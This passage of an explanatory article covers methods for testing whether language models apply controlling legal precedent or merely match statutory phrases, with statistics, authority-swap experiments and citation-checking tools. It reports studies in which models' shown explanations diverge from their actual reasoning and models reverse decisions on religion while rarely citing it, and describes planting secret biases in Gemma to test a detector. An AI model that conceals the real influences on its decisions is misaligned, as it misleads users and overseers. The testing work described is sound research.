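With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from 46% to 72%, so the model might get more than half of such cases wrong.

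*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this formula or a Bayesian one for small tests. The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), usually understates the uncertainty when there are few questions. It gives an impossible range of 91% to 101% for the 48 correct core cases, and an interval of zero width for a perfect score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong answers.

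Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the 50 pairs cover only five statutory terms, a model that has never seen the relevant decision on one term could miss all ten of that term's conflict cases, and the interval would understate the true uncertainty. Two pairs on each of 25 terms would be a better test than ten pairs on each of five.

### Ignorance of a case or failure to apply it

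The three sets of legal materials help separate the possible causes of a wrong answer. The table shows how different models would answer the question about the bolt.

| How the model answers | Statute alone | With *Yates* | With the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows *Yates* and applies the supplied law | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Doesn't know *Yates* but applies the supplied law | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
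| Matches the phrase | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Follows *Yates* from memory, whatever the prompt contains | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

To continue the example, suppose that adding the controlling cases raises the number of correct conflict answers from 30 to 44. The model corrects 15 of its 20 mistakes and makes one new one. The exact McNemar test compares the number of changes in each direction. If adding the cases had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 would happen about once in 2,000 tests.

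The 15 corrected answers suggest that the model either had not learned the cases or failed to recall them. A tester can distinguish these two possibilities by asking in a separate conversation what *Yates* held. If the model answers correctly, it had learned the case but didn't use it, which is closer to the shortcut than to a lack of knowledge.

Next, the tester replaces each real case with its invented opposite and compares the two runs question by question. Suppose the model answers every question in both runs with yes or no.

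| With the real case | With the invented case | Conflict cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35 | Applies the supplied law |
| Right | Wrong | 9 | Relies on memory or distrusts the invented case |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | Gives the literal answer both times |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Probably chance |

The verdict changed in 36 of the 50 cases (35 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row), or 72%. If paraphrasing alone changed 6 verdicts, or 12%, the precedent effect is 60 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect model.

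The five cases in which the model answered literally both times are the clearest evidence of the shortcut, because it followed the phrase even when it had the controlling decision. They make up 10% of the conflict cases, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%. The shortcut could not have been detected from the overall score of 78% with the statute alone.

A model could also pass the conflict cases by copying the outcome of whichever decision it received. To detect this, the tester should run the core cases with all three sets of materials and check that the answers stay the same. John Yates won his appeal, for example, so a model that copied that outcome would wrongly clear the contractor who burned the log.

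Another test is to vary a detail that has no legal weight, such as how sympathetic the defendant seems. *Judge AI* (2026) did this with a criminal appeal. The model's answers should not change in response.

A model succeeds in this test by following an invented case, but in practice that would be a failure if the case came from a careless brief. A high precedent effect doesn't mean that a model can distinguish good authority from bad, as the falsified legislation in the test by Molfetta and colleagues showed.

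### What the written reasoning is worth

When a model shows its reasoning, a tester can look for the step where the answer went wrong. A common sign of the shortcut is reasoning that quotes a statutory term but cites no case on its meaning. This is a reason to look further, but the omission does no harm when the term clearly applies to the facts, and it is correct when no court has interpreted the term. The omission is stronger evidence of the shortcut if the controlling case was in the prompt.

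Reasoning that states the court's definition but then applies the everyday one is a stronger sign of the shortcut, because ignorance of the definition can't explain it. A citation to the right case is weak evidence that the model applied it, since verdicts in the authority-swap experiment often stayed the same when the authority changed. A sentence that connects the holding to a fact, such as "nobody records information on a bolt", is better evidence. The tester can check it by changing the fact, perhaps so that the inspectors engrave their measurements on the bolt, to see whether the model at least reconsiders.

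A mistake in the reasoning may also have no effect on the answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced how each step in a chain of thought contributed to the conclusion. In reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, 79.6% of the erroneous steps did not connect to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% to a right one. These were math and science problems, and the proportions may differ in law. Still, a tester who finds a bad step should trace the later steps to see whether the conclusion depends on it.

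In the same study, steps that the model later commented on favorably were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% for steps it commented on negatively. When a model expresses doubt about a step in its legal reasoning, such as "but I am not sure this counts as use", that step deserves a closer look.

Young's hint experiment showed that the explanation a user sees is a poorer guide than the full reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a further analysis of the same questions and models, found that the explanation and the reasoning diverged in 19.6% to 94.7% of cases where a hint had swayed the answer, depending on the model.

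### Searching for influences that nobody suspected

A tester who writes pairs by hand can find only the cues that he or she thinks of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. They studied decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions by seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. Their software works in four steps:

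1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might affect the decision, such as the formality of the writing.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. Another model discards features whose edits change something else too, which removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The model under test decides both versions, and a McNemar test checks whether the reversals favor one version more than chance would explain.
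4. A language model reads the reasoning in the reversed cases. The software reports the feature only if the reasoning cites it as a justification in no more than 30% of them.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the first and as outweighed by good credit in the second. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

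The finding closest to a surface cue was that formal writing raised loan approvals by 3.3 points for Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points for Gemma 3 27B. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to secretly favor certain features, and the software detected 85% of these planted biases.

The method would need changes to work on statutory phrases. A model that matches phrases often cites the phrase as its reason, as in "he uses a pistol, so he uses a firearm". The last step would count that as an admitted influence and discard it. For law, the software should instead check whether the reasoning states the phrase's legal meaning.

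Detecting small effects also requires many questions. In a test of 50 pairs, an effect of 3.7 percentage points would change a net of about two verdicts, too few to distinguish from chance. Lawyers can't check thousands of edited cases by hand, and an automatic edit that inserts a statutory phrase could easily change the facts. The software also can't find a feature that the first model doesn't propose, and some of the unmentioned features it does find may be legitimate reasons for a verdict.

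### What a lawyer can check

A lawyer who receives a memo written with AI often has no access to the model, but the simplest check requires only the memo and the controlling case. The lawyer finds the word the answer depends on and replaces it with the court's definition. In the flawed chain about the drug dealer Cole, the model reasoned that he "uses" his pistol to protect his drugs. Under the definition from *Bailey*, this means that he actively employs the pistol, which is plainly false because it never leaves his locked trunk.

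If the memo doesn't define the word, the lawyer should look up the statute in an annotated code or a citator. Starting from the memo's citations won't work, because the missing case isn't among them.

A lawyer who can use the same chatbot can also describe the facts without the statutory word, paste in the controlling opinion, or ask how courts have interpreted the term before giving any facts. Each question needs a new conversation, and repeating the question a few times shows how much the answers vary by chance. If the answers conflict, the lawyer shouldn't rely on any of them without further research, but even if they agree, the model may be making the same mistake each time.

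Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free case database CourtListener, offers tools for checking citations. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes them:

- Citation Lookup finds the case that a citation refers to, one citation at a time.
- A version for developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in the database.
- A connector lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener directly.

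Hicks stresses that the lookup shows only that a case exists. Somebody still has to read the case to see whether it supports the point.

The lookup also doesn't show whether a case is still good law. Commercial citators do, but they are expensive because publishers pay lawyers to analyze the thousands of decisions that US courts issue each day (Gao, 2025, *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*). Free Law Project is building a free citator with language models. By September 2025, 30 legal experts were reading cases to create a benchmark for such tools (Gao, 2025, *Citator Expert Annotation Project*). The citator was still unfinished in November 2026.

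AI can do some of the reading, but it makes many errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, put mistakes into excerpts from real briefs and had models with search tools look for them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the mistakes overall and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 was correct in 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the mistakes. A citation's absence from a database is also weak evidence that it is fake. Of the genuine citations missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as invented.

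Even a real, accurately quoted source may not justify a legal claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a dissent, an agency's FAQ and a controlling statute support different kinds of claim. A memo could quote Justice Kagan's dissent in *Yates* word for word to show that a fish is a tangible object. The case exists and the passage supports the point, but a majority of the Court rejected that reading.

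Citation checkers also can't flag a case that a memo should have cited but didn't. A memo would pass every citation check described here if it quoted the statute from *Yates* accurately, cited no cases and concluded that the contractor's bolt was a tangible object.
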